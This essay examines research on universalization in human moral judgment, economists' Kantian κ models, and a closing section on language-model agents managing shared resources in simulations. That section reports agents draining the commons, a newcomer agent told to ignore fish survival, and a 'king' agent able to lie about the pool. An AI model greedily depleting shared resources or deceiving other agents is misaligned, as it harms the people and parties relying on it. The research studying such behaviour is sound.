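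But some of the 27% may have been careless. If everyone had a fixed opinion but gave the wrong answer by accident 5% of the time, about 26% of people would vary at least once in six answers (1 − 0.95⁶). Random mistakes can't explain the whole pattern, though, because they wouldn't produce a drop at the threshold.

The 27% could also be too low, because people who read almost the same story six times may repeat their first answer to seem consistent. The 32-point gap in the first experiment is some evidence of an underestimate, since it implies that at least 32% of those participants would have answered differently if they had read the other version. Levine and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could check by comparing only each person's first answer. The percentage also depends on who is counted. The 27% is about 95 people, or 14% of the 700 recruited before the researchers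 excluded half of them.

The people who always accepted John's act may have been judging by its actual outcome or by the absence of a rule. Levine and colleagues connect the 18% who always rejected it with the 14.6% of people in a separate group who thought even one hook would leave the fishermen worse off. The percentages are similar, but nobody asked the same people both questions.

For the queue study, Kwon and colleagues analysed each person's ratings separately. Universalization was a statistically significant predictor for 25 of the 39 people (64%). Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 49% to 79%. We would expect about two people to pass the test by chance even if nobody universalized, and the test could miss people who universalize but give erratic ratings.

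The same analysis found that the number of places lost predicted the ratings of 59% of participants, total welfare 51%, time lost 31% and inequality 26%. With the 64% for universalization, these add up to 231%, so on average more than two of the five measures predicted a person's ratings. The 64% therefore includes people for whom universalization was only one of several considerations.

This helps explain why the queue study's figure is so much higher. A participant who lowers a rating from 40 to 10 because of what would happen if everyone cut still finds the act acceptable. The queue analysis can detect that change, which a yes-or-no question about John would miss. Kwon and colleagues call people who universalize "a substantial minority", which matches the fishing study, but the queue study's 64% is a majority.

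Far more people recognize the reasoning than seem to use it in the fishing stories. In the high-interest story, 86% of people who rated the "everyone" explanation found it convincing, but 44% of those who judged John without seeing the explanation accepted what he did. Some people may understand the argument but not think of it themselves, although the raters had also been told that the act was wrong.

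### Children and the path of rocks

Levine and colleagues tested children aged 4 to 11 whom they met on Boston Common, a public park. They first used simple picture stories to check that each child understood English and could judge actions as "Okay" or "not Okay". They excluded 28 children who failed this check or later questions, leaving 191 with an average age of seven and a half.

In one test story, children walk home along a path made of rocks. Jimmy collects rocks and would like to take one from the path. In the low-interest version, he is the only child who wants one. In the high-interest version, all the children collect rocks and would like one, but the others have decided not to take any because they want the path to stay intact. Each child in the study heard one low-interest and one high-interest story, in either order.

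The main comparison uses only the first story each child heard. Children accepted the act more often in the low-interest version (p = 0.009). The effect size (Cramér's V) was 0.19, which in this case means a gap of about 19 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is 0.06 to 0.34, so the true gap could be quite small.

The researchers didn't know in advance how many children they would need, so they planned to rely on a Bayes factor, which doesn't require a fixed sample size. It was 5.58, which is moderate evidence that the others' interest mattered. The children's answers were 5.58 times as probable if it mattered as if it didn't, so someone who thought both equally likely beforehand should now be about 85% confident that it matters.

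The evidence from the children who judged both stories is weaker. Of these 180 children, 79% gave the same answer twice, with slightly more rejecting both acts than accepting both. As universalization predicts, 14% accepted the low-interest act and rejected the high-interest one, while 6% did the reverse. A split as uneven as 26 to 11 would be unlikely if the children who switched had done so at random (p = 0.02), but the difference amounts to only 8% of the 180 children.

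That is less than half the gap for the first stories. If equal numbers of children heard the stories in each order, the second stories alone must have shown almost no effect. Children may have been repeating their first answer, which is a good reason to analyze the first stories separately. However, Levine and colleagues say they did so because few children had switched, which suggests they chose this analysis after seeing the answers.

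The researchers also gave the same stories to 201 adults, whose judgments depended much more on the others' interest than the children's did. If all 201 were in the analysis, the reported test statistic implies an effect size of about 0.46, more than twice the children's. The paper says the adults found the high-interest act more permissible, but this must be a slip, because it also reports replicating the earlier result.

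The researchers found no significant effect of age among the children, but this doesn't show that the youngest reasoned like the oldest. The 185 first answers were spread over eight years of age and two versions of the story, so there were only about a dozen for each age and version. The study could easily have missed a gradual improvement, and there were too few four-year-olds to show much on their own. MIT News reported that children as young as four "can use this type of reasoning", a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The researchers advise caution because the children's experiment didn't test all the model's predictions or include all the checks used with adults.

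The children's experiment varied only how many others were interested. Its most important omission is a test that removes the limit, since that test counted against the simple norm-based model for adults. A child who hears that everybody else has decided to leave the rocks alone may conclude that there is a rule against taking them, or that taking one would upset the others. The child could reach either conclusion without imagining the path disappearing. A story in which the other children leave the rocks alone even though the supply is endless would help to separate these explanations from universalization.

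### What the children's answers mean for Kohlberg

Kohlberg thought that universalization came late, if at all, but he assigned people to stages based on the reasons they gave. Vaish and Tomasello note in *The Early Ontogeny of Human Cooperation and Morality* that Piaget likewise studied only the moral judgments that children could put into words.

Levine and colleagues asked children for verdicts but not reasons, so their results don't test Kohlberg's description of how people justify their moral judgments. The results count against the broader idea that universalization plays no part in moral judgment until people can argue for it, but only if the children were thinking about what would happen to the path.

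We still need a second study of universalization in children. Le Pargneux cites no other in his 2025 review. The experiments by White and colleagues were about children lining up for snacks, but only adults took part.

Related research suggests young children understand agreements. Le Pargneux describes an experiment by Winter and Tomasello in which children chose between their own way of playing a game and another child's. Five-year-olds were more likely to play the other child's way if they had agreed to, but three-year-olds were not. In another experiment, a puppet abandoned a game it had agreed to play with a child. Children aged three and five protested least when the puppet had asked to leave and they had said yes.

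These children seem to have understood that an agreement binds people until they release one another. Jimmy's case is harder because nobody has agreed to anything, so a child has to work out what would happen if everyone felt free to take a rock. Le Pargneux also warns that many studies of children's commitments are small and some have mixed results.

### Twenty countries

Most of the adult evidence comes from the United States. In the queue study, all but one person in each group had grown up there. *How universal is universalization?* extends the research to 2,652 people in 20 countries, using a video game designed not to depend on language. This makes comparisons easier than with written stories, where small differences in translation could change people's answers. The study found that universalization played an important role in judgments about rule-breaking in every country, although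 its strength varied.

This is good evidence that the reasoning isn't peculiar to Americans, but it doesn't show that most people in each country universalize. A country's average can show the effect because a few people care a great deal about what would happen if everyone broke the rule, or because nearly everyone cares a little. Twenty countries also leave out most of the world, and how well each sample represents its country depends on who took part.

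The samples averaged about 133 people per country. When half of a sample that size gives a particular answer, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. Some differences between countries will therefore be due to chance, and ranking the countries reliably would take larger samples.

Levine and colleagues' formula separates how strict people are (β) from how much they universalize (τ). People in a country with strict rules about lines might disapprove of most cutting, but still disapprove more where a jam would form if everyone did it. They would then differ from people in a more relaxed country in β, but not necessarily in τ. The 20-country study found that the strength of universalization varied between countries, which is closer to a difference in τ.

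Research on other moral judgments has found a similar mix of agreement and variation. Awad and colleagues, in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (2020), analysed how 70,000 people judged three dilemmas about sacrificing one life to save several. People in every country ranked the three sacrifices in the same order of acceptability, but how acceptable they found them differed between countries. The researchers concluded that basic cognitive processes explain the shared order better than cultural norms do.

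The same explanation could apply to universalization, but people in different countries might also learn it independently, because they all have to share things that run out. Le Pargneux describes a theory by the game theorist Ken Binmore that people everywhere judge fairness by working out what they would agree to if they didn't know which person they would turn out to be. But they learn from their culture how to compare one person's gains and losses with another's. If so, two people from different cultures could imagine the same jam at a well and disagree about how much the delay matters.

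### Different people or different occasions

Levine and colleagues and Kwon and colleagues leave open whether some adults are universalizers by temperament or most adults universalize only on some occasions. If the tendency is a stable trait, we can ask whether age, education or culture predicts it. If people switch between methods, we need to know what makes them switch.

A single judgment from each person can't show how many people universalize. The results of the first fishing experiment could have come from either of two populations. In one, 32% of people always universalize, 44% always accept John's act and 24% always reject it. In the other, everyone is alike, with a 76% chance of accepting the act when nobody else is interested and a 44% chance when everybody is.

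The third fishing experiment gives some evidence that people don't constantly switch methods. If they chose a method afresh for each question, universalizing 30% of the time and otherwise accepting John's act, about 24% (0.7⁴) would accept his act every time on the fragile lake, where universal use would do harm at four of the six levels of interest. On the sturdier lake, where it would do harm at only two levels, 49% would. Across both lakes, 55% actually did. Another 18% rejected his act every time, which this kind of switching can't explain at all. But people answered all six questions in one sitting, so they may have settled on a method for that story without using it elsewhere.

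The closest evidence about switching concerns virtual bargaining. In *Resource‐Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*, Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues varied how much was at stake when someone could earn money by altering another person's property without permission. According to Le Pargneux, about a third of participants only followed the rule, a third only imagined a bargain, and a third switched between the two. If universalization works similarly, both explanations are right about some people.

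Wu and colleagues also found that judgments depend on the stakes. They asked 200 people about either a doctor deciding whom to treat first or a man offered money to paint his neighbours' doors. When the patients' conditions were more serious, the average rating for treating the first person in line fell from 5.6 to 4.0 on a seven-point scale. When the payment rose from $50,000 to $5 million, the average rating for accepting it rose from 4.4 to 5.3.

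However, each participant saw only one version, so the researchers couldn't observe anyone switching to a more demanding method. Someone who always imagined a bargain might also approve more of the larger payment, because it leaves more money to share with the neighbours.

Effort might be another reason to switch, since *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* describes universalization as slow and demanding. If that is right, people in a hurry should pay less attention to how many others want the hook. Similar experiments on weighing consequences have had mixed results, though. In some that Wu and colleagues cite, time pressure or distraction made people less likely to judge by consequences, but one found no effect and another found the opposite. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* suggests that people also prefer some kinds of judgment to others, so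 even someone with plenty of time might not universalize.

A better test would ask the same people to judge fishing stories and queue videos several weeks apart. If universalizing is a stable trait, people who respond to the number of interested people in the fishing stories should also respond to what would happen if everyone did the same in the queue videos. If the situation matters more, a person's judgments of the fishing stories should be a poor predictor of their judgments of the queues, and the same person should judge differently when the stakes or the time available change.

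## From judging others to restraining oneself

The people in the fishing and queue studies judged what others did without giving up anything themselves, so they could condemn John for using his hook and still use one if they got to keep the extra catch. To find out whether people who universalize also restrain themselves, researchers have to watch them make choices that affect their own earnings. Economists do this with laboratory games played for money, often using a model that Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull published in 2013.

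### A weight on the imagined payoff

In Alger and Weibull's model, a person chooses x to maximize

(1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x)

Here x is what the person does, y is what the others do, and π is the person's own material payoff. The person will get π(x, y), but would get π(x, x) if everyone else did x too. The parameter κ (kappa), which lies between 0 and 1, is the weight on this imagined payoff. Someone with κ = 0 is purely self-interested, while someone with κ = 1 does whatever would give them the highest payoff if everyone did it.

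Suppose each user of a fishery earns 10 if everyone respects a catch limit, 12 if only that user breaks it, and 2 if everyone breaks it. When the others respect the limit, respecting it is worth 10 whatever κ is, because the actual and imagined payoffs are the same. Breaking it is worth 12(1 − κ) + 2κ, or 12 − 10κ, which is less than 10 if κ exceeds 0.2. So even a person who gives the imagined payoff only modest weight will hold back when breaking the limit alone would gain them 2 but everyone breaking it would lose them 8.

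A κ of 0.1 would make no difference to this yes-or-no choice, but it could matter when people choose an amount, such as how much income to conceal. *Universalization and the Origins of Fiscal Capacity* (Muñoz-Sobrado, 2025) applies the model to tax evasion. Citizens conceal income in proportion to 1 − κφ, where φ is what each citizen gets back when every citizen pays one unit of tax. If φ is 1.5, someone with a κ of 0.1 conceals 15% less than a selfish person would. Ewing's taxpayer would therefore still cheat, but would pay more tax than self-interest requires.

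Evolution offers one reason to expect κ to be positive. According to *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022), Alger and Weibull showed that evolution favours self-interest if people meet at random, but can favour a positive κ if similar people tend to meet, because cooperators then face other cooperators more often than chance would predict.

### Everyone doing it, or everyone free to do it

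Alger and Weibull's formula evaluates an act by what would happen if everyone did it, whereas Levine and colleagues' formula uses what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. The number of interested people therefore doesn't affect the result of Alger and Weibull's formula. Even if none of John's neighbours wants the hook, π(x, x) is still the payoff when all twenty users of the lake use it and no fish are left. The formula gives him the same reason to hold back whether nobody else is interested or everybody is, although people judged him more harshly in the second case. It also counts against becoming a dentist, because it evaluates that choice as if everyone made it.

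One fix is to let x be a plan, such as "use the hook if you want it". If everyone followed that plan, only the interested parties would use the hook. Economists already do something similar for games with different roles, by having players choose a plan for every role they might have been given. This would also help with the tour boat. John's own payoff as the owner gives him no reason to refrain, but he has a reason if he considers that he could have been one of the nineteen fishermen.

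The repair does not settle which differences between people the plan should account for. Grillo (2026) notes that it can be hard to say what acting alike means when people's situations differ. He treats their strategies as alike if together they divide the gains from cooperation equally or proportionally. In John Roemer's Kantian optimization, people instead imagine everyone changing their contributions by the same proportion.

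Economists also differ on how to extend the formula to groups. Some put weight κ on a world in which everyone copies the person. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) instead has each of the others independently copy the person with probability κ. The two versions are equivalent for two people, but not for the twenty on John's lake. With κ at 0.1, the first version gives a weight of 10% to the lake's collapse. The second gives only about a 0.2% chance of at least eight users, which is enough for a collapse, but a 58% chance of at least three, which is enough for some harm. Most estimates of κ come from two-player games, so they can't show which version better describes people in a group.

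### Estimates from eighteen games

The most detailed estimates come from *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* (van Leeuwen and Alger, 2023). At Tilburg University in the Netherlands, 136 people played 18 two-player games. Six were versions of the prisoner's dilemma in which the second player saw whether the first had cooperated before choosing. Six were trust games, in which the first player could invest money and the second could share the proceeds or keep most of them. The other six were ultimatum games, in which the first player could propose an unequal split and the second could reject it, leaving both with little.

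Participants said what they would do in each role and what they expected others to do. They knew they were equally likely to get either role, and they earned an average of €18.80.

One of the trust games shows how these choices can reveal κ. If the first player doesn't invest, both get 30 points. If the first player invests and the second shares, both get R points, but if the second keeps the money, the first gets 10 and the second gets 90. Someone who expects the other player to keep the money, and cares only about what will actually happen, should ignore R. But someone who would share in the second role, and who universalizes, also imagines meeting a person like themselves. If they don't mind earning less than the other player, they will invest when

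2κ(R − 30) ≥ 20(1 − κ)

The left side is the imagined gain, doubled because they would get it in both roles. The right side is the 20 points they actually expect to lose. A person with a κ of 0.25 would invest when R is 70 but not when it is 50.

Van Leeuwen and Alger estimated three things for each person: κ, dislike of earning less than the other player, and dislike of earning more. They set aside 24 people with extreme estimates. Among the other 112, the median κ was 0.10 and the mean 0.13, and values ranged from −0.16 to 0.72. When the researchers sorted people into two or three types, every type had a κ between 0.09 and 0.15. The types differed mainly in how they felt about inequality.

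A κ of 0.1 is too low for restraint in the fishery example, where breaking the limit would be worth 11 and respecting it 10. A typical participant's dislike of being ahead would lower the 11 to about 10.5, still above 10. But these figures assume that every extra euro matters equally. When the researchers assumed that people value money logarithmically, so that an extra euro matters less the more they have, the typical κ rose to 0.20 and the model fitted better. In the fishery, the same assumption lowers the κ needed for restraint from 0.2 to about 0.1, because the loss from falling from 10 to 2 then far outweighs the gain from rising from 10 to 12. So the estimates from the same laboratory choices predict that a typical person would break the limit under the first assumption and respect it under the second.

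The researchers also tested how much κ helps to predict choices in a game they had left out of the estimation. Self-interest predicted 48.8% of choices correctly, and attitudes to inequality raised this to 55.2%. Adding κ raised it only to 55.5%, while adding reciprocity (treating people according to how they have behaved) raised it to 59.1%. With logarithmic values, κ helped substantially more in the models with one or two types. The simplest good model of each person's choices included κ for 19% of people and the dislike of being ahead for 69%. With only 18 games per person, this method could easily miss a small κ.

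### Six explanations of one game

*Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma* (Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues, 2020) compared κ directly with other motives. In the study, 96 students in Zurich played one game in both roles and stated what they expected others to do. Each player earned 30 if both cooperated and 10 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player earned 5 and the other 50. As second players, 47% of the students never cooperated and 38% cooperated only if the first player had.

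The researchers divided students into four groups by their choices as second players, and fitted six models to each group. In one model, "conditional welfare", people care about the other player's earnings, but care less when they are behind. The table gives the share of students whose choices each model could explain. The adjusted score subtracts a penalty for models that would fit almost any behaviour. The last column gives the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is similar to the AIC but penalizes extra parameters more heavily. A lower BIC is better.

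| Model | Choices explained | Adjusted score | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 28% | 0.16 | 316 |
| Altruism | 40% | 0.02 | 323 |
| Inequality aversion | 53% | 0.28 | 263 |
| Conditional welfare | 76% | 0.26 | 208 |
| Reciprocity | 76% | 0.26 | 218 |
| Alger and Weibull's κ | 70% | 0.33 | 289 |

The κ model has the best adjusted score but only the fourth-best BIC. When the researchers treated all the students as one group, their best estimate of κ was 0, and the model did no better than the self-interest model. This single game is weak evidence that universalization is people's main motive.

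The κ model also needs an implausibly high κ to explain the students who returned cooperation. Returning it costs the second player 20, or 10 on average across the two roles, since each is equally likely. If everyone cooperated first, the average payoff would be 30 if everyone also returned cooperation and 27.5 if nobody did, so the imagined gain is only 2.5. A person will therefore return cooperation if 2.5κ ≥ 10(1 − κ), which requires a κ of at least 0.8. The Tilburg estimates can be much lower because they come from a model that also allows people to dislike being ahead.

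Measuring expectations matters because people might hold back only because they believe others really will do the same. In Zurich, students who returned cooperation expected 67% of others to return it, those who never cooperated expected 35%, and the true figure was 47%. The same problem arose with John, since his critics might have expected his neighbours to follow him. Both laboratory studies account for each person's stated expectations, so what they attribute to universalization isn't simply this belief.

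### Reminding people of the other role

If universalization affects conduct, making it easier to imagine everyone acting the same way should change what people do. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2024) tested this with a choice like selling a defective product, in which one person could gain at another's expense. Roles were always assigned at random, but the instructions mentioned this for only half of the decisions. Participants chose the selfish option less often when the instructions reminded them that they could have either role.

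In the researchers' model, a person who doesn't think about the other role takes the money if G ≥ β(G + L), where β is their dislike of being ahead. A person who does think about it takes the money only if G − κL ≥ β(G + L). Suppose G is 10, L is 20 and β is 0.3. The right side is then 9. Without the reminder, the left side is 10, so the person takes the money. With the reminder and a κ of 0.1, the left side is 8, so they don't.

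There is another possible explanation. People who got the reminder chose before learning their role, so the kind option would cost them money only half the time, but they may have felt just as good about choosing it.

Participants were also more selfish when the instructions called them buyers and sellers, although the payoffs were identical. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* points out that if π is simply money, Alger and Weibull's formula depends only on outcomes. A fixed κ therefore can't explain an effect of wording. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe estimated κ and β separately for the two wordings and found some large differences, so a κ measured in one setting may not carry over to another.

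The reminder asked people to imagine a change of roles, which is closer to Hare's debtor imagining himself as the creditor's victim than to asking "What if everybody did that?" Economists have also shown people moral messages before games about contributing to a common fund, but urging people to contribute goes beyond asking them a question. A cleaner test would have people harvest a shared resource for real money, and ask some of them "What if everybody did that?" and the rest a neutral question. Researchers have already tried similar prompts on AI agents.

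### Deriving what people call appropriate

The κ model can also predict judgments. *On Injunctive Norms* (Juan-Bartroli, 2025), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, treats an act as more socially appropriate the more each person would earn if everyone did it. Dividing Alger and Weibull's formula by 1 − κ gives a person's actual payoff plus κ/(1 − κ) times this measure of appropriateness. A person with a κ of 0.1 therefore gives appropriateness about 11% as much weight as their actual payoff.

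The two versions predict the same choices, so behavior alone can't show whether people universalize or just follow a norm with the same content. For example, someone who avoids overfishing may have thought about what would happen if everyone overfished, or may just have learned a rule against it.

Juan-Bartroli had 203 people in Toulouse rate how appropriate various choices were in seven situations. Participants could win €7 by matching the most common rating in their session, so the ratings reflect their guesses about others' answers as well as their own views. In the prisoner's dilemma, they rated cooperation as more appropriate than defection, and changing what a lone cooperator earned made no significant difference to the ratings. Both results fit the theory, which is based on what happens when everyone makes the same choice, so a lone cooperator's earnings don't matter.

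The theory failed when generosity was wasteful. In one situation, four people each had €10 and could contribute to a common fund. In one version, every euro in the fund paid €0.30 to each person, so they would each end up with €12 if they all contributed everything. In the other version it paid only €0.20, which would leave them each with €8. Someone who universalized should disapprove of contributing in the second version. People still rated larger contributions as more appropriate, though they rated the largest ones lower than in the first version.

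Something similar happened when a group needed a volunteer. Everyone would get €10 if at least one person volunteered, but each volunteer would pay €5. If everyone volunteers with the same probability, the group earns the most when that probability is about 59% in a group of three and 21% in a group of sixteen, because extra volunteers waste money. But participants thought it most appropriate to volunteer for certain in both groups, so people seem to approve of sacrifice even when they wouldn't want everyone to make it. Juan-Bartroli can explain these results by adding a concern for other people's payoffs.

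### Whether the same people do both

None of these experiments shows that the people who condemn a breach by universalizing are the ones who hold back. The fishing and queue studies measured judgments but not conduct, while the Tilburg and Zurich studies measured conduct without asking for moral judgments. Juan-Bartroli came closer, because his participants also completed a questionnaire that included a measure of universalization and a separate task that measured how willing they were to follow rules. Those who scored higher on universalization followed rules more. But following an experimenter's rule is different from holding back when no rule exists, as John would have to.

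Willingness to punish selfishness is a poor substitute for this evidence, because people who punish it may not be unselfish themselves. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) studies the ultimatum game, in which people can give up money to reject a stingy offer. In its model, people reject offers only if they dislike being worse off than the other person. A higher κ can make people with this dislike reject more offers, but κ alone never leads to rejection. Using the Tilburg data, the model predicts that two kinds of people with similar values of κ would reject low offers. When free to divide the money as they liked, one kind would give nothing and the other would give a substantial share.

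An experiment could test whether judgment guides conduct by having the same people judge John when different numbers of others are interested in the hook and, some weeks later, fish for real money from a shared stock with a known threshold. The experimenter could vary how many of the other players would profit from a better hook. If people's judgments guide their conduct, those who object to John only when many others are interested should refrain from using the hook when many other players would profit from it. If they act as Alger and Weibull's formula predicts, the number of others who want the hook should not affect their choice. If they condemn John but use the hook themselves, their judgments would be a poor guide to how they treat a shared resource.

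## What happens when AI agents are given the question

Researchers can put "What if everybody did that?" into an AI agent's instructions and measure how much it takes from a shared resource. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tried a version of this with fourteen language models in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Newer models have since surpassed all of them, but later experiments borrow heavily from the design.

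### A lake, a pasture and a river

Their simulation, GovSim, gives five agents running on the same model a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch. They then see one another's catches and talk, and the remaining stock doubles, up to the lake's 100-ton capacity. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses for good. Otherwise the simulation ends after 12 months. Two other versions apply the same arithmetic to sheep on a pasture and factories polluting a river. Each agent is instructed to maximize its own long-run income.

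Piatti and colleagues define the sustainable threshold as

f(t) = max{x : 2(h(t) − x) ≥ h(t)}

where h(t) is the stock at the start of month t and x is the group's total catch. This works out as half the stock, so from a full lake the five agents can take 50 tons, or 10 each. Agents who do this every month end up with 120 tons each, while agents who empty the lake in the first month get 20. The threshold only stops the stock from falling further. If it has already dropped to 80 tons, a catch of 40 keeps it at 80 forever.

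Most models emptied the resource within a month or two. GPT-4o did best, lasting all 12 months in 8 of 15 runs.

The researchers then added a sentence to each agent's memory. In the fishing version, this was a warning that the fish population would shrink next month if everyone fished more than a stated number of tons. With this hint, the resource lasted 4 months longer on average, each agent harvested 29 more units, and efficiency rose by 24 percentage points. Efficiency is an agent's harvest divided by 120, so the last two figures are the same result in different units.

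The averages conceal large differences between models. The table gives the average number of months the resource lasted without and with the hint.

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 → 4.4 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.0 → 12.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 12.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.0 → 12.0 | 1.0 → 10.4 | 1.0 → 2.2 |
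| GPT-3.5 | 1.4 → 8.0 | 1.0 → 5.8 | 1.0 → 8.2 |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 → 12.0 | 6.6 → 12.0 | 9.2 → 12.0 |

Without the hint, two of the 42 combinations of model and resource lasted the full 12 months in every run. Among the other 40, the hint made no difference to survival in 8 and made every run last the full 12 months in 10. In the published results for the hint, a row labelled GPT-4 seems to belong to GPT-4-turbo, because the improvements it lists match that model's results without the hint.

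### A question or a number

Piatti and colleagues attribute the gain to universalization. They suggest that an agent inclined to catch as many fish as it can will see the problem once it considers everyone doing the same. But the hint gives the agent a limit of 10 tons without prompting it to consider its own plan, so an agent can do well just by catching that amount.

It is unclear which limit the agents saw. The formula defines f(t) as the whole group's catch, which is 50 tons from a full lake. A warning about everyone taking more than 50 tons would be useless, since five catches of 50 tons would need 250 tons. The printed river hint uses 10, a single agent's share, so the agents probably saw the per-agent limit.

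The hint also leaves out the number of others who would like to do the same, which matters most in the human model. GovSim never varies this number, because all five agents have the same goal.

GovSim also differs from John's lake in that a single agent can do harm by itself. John's hook is harmless on its own, so people who object to it have to imagine others using it. In GovSim, if four agents take 10 tons each and the fifth takes 20, only 40 tons remain, and the next month begins with 80. The fifth agent has also reduced its own future income, so even a selfish agent has a reason to hold back once it knows the limit.

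The agents' monthly conversations may also have helped, because five agents who have all read the same number can easily agree on it as a quota. Among the models that sometimes sustained the resource without the hint, removing the conversations increased overuse by 22%.

Several controls could separate these explanations. One group of agents could read that the sustainable catch is 10 tons each, with no mention of what everyone else does. If they did as well as agents with the full hint, the number alone would be enough. A second group could get only the question, "What would happen to the lake if everyone caught as much as you plan to?" A third could read that the fish will decline if everyone takes more than 15 tons, which is true but misleading because they will also decline if everyone takes 12. Agents that copy the number would catch 15, while agents that work through the consequences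 of their own plan would catch less.

The best test of human-like judgment would vary how much the other agents want to catch while keeping their actual catches the same. Suppose the other four agents will each catch 5 tons. In one version they want no more than that, and in the other each wants 20 but is holding back to protect the fish. An agent that looks only at actual outcomes could take up to 30 tons in both versions, and an agent that copies the hint would take 10 in both. An agent that universalizes as people do would take less when the others are holding back.

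Piatti and colleagues compared only agents with the hint and agents without it. The 2026 experiments described below also lack these controls, though some show what agents do without the hint.

### What agents get wrong without the hint

In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim with a newer model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and removed both the hint and the conversations. They wanted to see whether agents could coordinate unaided, and the hint would have supplied the reasoning they were testing for. Because no agent received the hint, the experiment can't measure its effect.

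With ReAct, a standard method in which the model reasons about the situation and then acts, the resource lasted only 26.5% of the 12 rounds on average. In a version with up to 100 agents, Yuan and colleagues found a common mistake behind this. Agents correctly calculated that a full pool recovers if half of it is left, but then each took the other half for itself, which would be sustainable only for a single harvester. Telling agents their share would correct this mistake, but so would asking them what would happen if everyone took half. This suggests that the question could help even when agents aren't told their share.

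Other agents first predicted what the rest would do. The resource lasted for between 16% and 47% of the rounds, depending on the method. Many of these agents expected the others to harvest heavily and tried to harvest before them. They resemble the pessimistic reasoner in the fishing studies, who sees no point in sparing fish that will be lost anyway.

Yuan and colleagues' own method, also called Theory of Scene, has the agent work out whether what one agent takes is lost to the others and, if so, divide the resource between them. With this method the resource lasted 85% of the rounds. The agents usually divided the sustainable half of the pool by the number of agents, which gives the same figure as GovSim's hint. In longer games of 120 rounds, they typically harvested the right amount until one round when they divided the whole pool instead of half, which is enough to destroy a resource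 that can't recover.

The version with 100 agents also shows a limit of universalization. The pool still holds 100 units, and agents must harvest whole units. If everyone takes one, nothing is left. An agent that asks what would happen if everyone did the same will therefore take nothing, although the pool could safely provide 50 units every round. To harvest those 50 units, the agents need a rota or some other rule that treats them differently, like the vacationers taking turns with the hook.

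### A warning without a number

The agents in *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) received a general warning, unlike those in GovSim. Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 managed household electricity and could draw on a shared reserve at night. They couldn't communicate. Each agent's prompt included an instruction to keep its own supply going and a warning that drawing heavily on the reserve could reduce future capacity for the whole group, without specifying how much was too much.

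The reserve gains rS(1 − S/K) of energy per round, where S is the energy stored, K is the capacity and r is the rate of renewal. The gain is largest, at rK/4, when the reserve is half full. The four agents together needed 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per round from the reserve, and the researchers varied r so that the largest gain was 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh.

All three models preserved the reserve when replenishment could cover their needs, and overdrew it when it couldn't. Over 24 rounds at the lowest replenishment rate, the reserve averaged between 39% and 58% below the half-full level, depending on the model. It ran nearly empty in 29 of 30 runs.

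The shortage was small. At the lowest rate, each agent needed 2.75 kWh but could sustainably draw about 2.3. They could have closed the gap by switching off some appliances or contributing more of their daytime surplus. So a warning that heavy use harms everyone did not prevent overuse, at least when agents had to work out the limit for themselves. Also asking them what would happen if everyone drew the same amount would be a good test of whether that question helps when agents aren't told the limit.

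At the lowest rate, increasing the reasoning effort reduced Gemini's average shortfall from 46% to 10%. It did not significantly change the results of the other two models.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated what purely self-interested agents would do if they planned ahead. Such agents preserve the reserve if they value each round at 95% of the one before, but drain it if they value each at 90%. At 90%, the average shortfall at the lowest rate is 58%, almost the same as Grok's. The models therefore behaved like impatient agents, although poor planning, a misunderstanding of how the reserve renews itself or a failure to coordinate could also have produced this pattern. In this setting, self-interested agents could in principle protect the shared resource by planning ahead, without universalizing.

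In a 2025 study by Nguyen and colleagues, agents sustained a shared resource better when they explicitly considered future consequences, according to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026).

### One agent with more power

Foresight and restraint by most of the group may not be enough if one member doesn't share them. Piatti and colleagues tested this by adding a newcomer to groups of GPT-4o agents and telling it to make money and not to care whether any fish survived. The share of runs lasting 12 months fell from 53% to 33%.

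In some of Borah's games, one agent has more power than the rest. Four copies of the same model share a pool of $120. After each of 12 rounds, whatever is left doubles, up to the original $120. In the game among equals, all four agents move at the same time and can take up to $30 each. In another game, a "king" sees what three "peasants" have taken and can then take everything left. In a third, the king also announces how much the pool contains, and can lie about it. In the "boss" game, one agent moves last but has the same $30 limit as the others.

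Eleven models played all four games. The share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds was on average 35% lower with a boss than among equals, 73% lower with a king and 87% lower with a king who could lie. GPT-5 preserved the pool in every run with a boss but in none with a king. GPT-4o preserved it in every run of both games, but in only 60% of runs when the king could lie.

The pool collapsed sooner when the leader took a larger share of what remained (r = −0.86 across the eleven models). This is partly arithmetic. If three peasants take $15 each from a full pool, a king who takes more than $15 will shrink it.

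Borah also tested how well six of the models could reason about the game. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount in 100% of the test questions, but when it played every role in the game with a king, the pool collapsed within one or two rounds. Reasoning scores had little relation to survival in the unequal games. The correlation was stronger in the game among equals (r = 0.74), but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.091) and depended heavily on o4-mini, the only model whose pool collapsed in that game.

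Piatti and colleagues had found a much stronger relation among the 2024 models, where the ability to choose a sustainable harvest accounted for 92% of the variation in how long the resource lasted. Those models differed greatly in basic arithmetic, whereas all six of Borah's scored at least 92% on a question about long-term payoffs and nearly 100% on calculating the next pool. Because all six did well on these tests, the scores can't explain why some of them failed.

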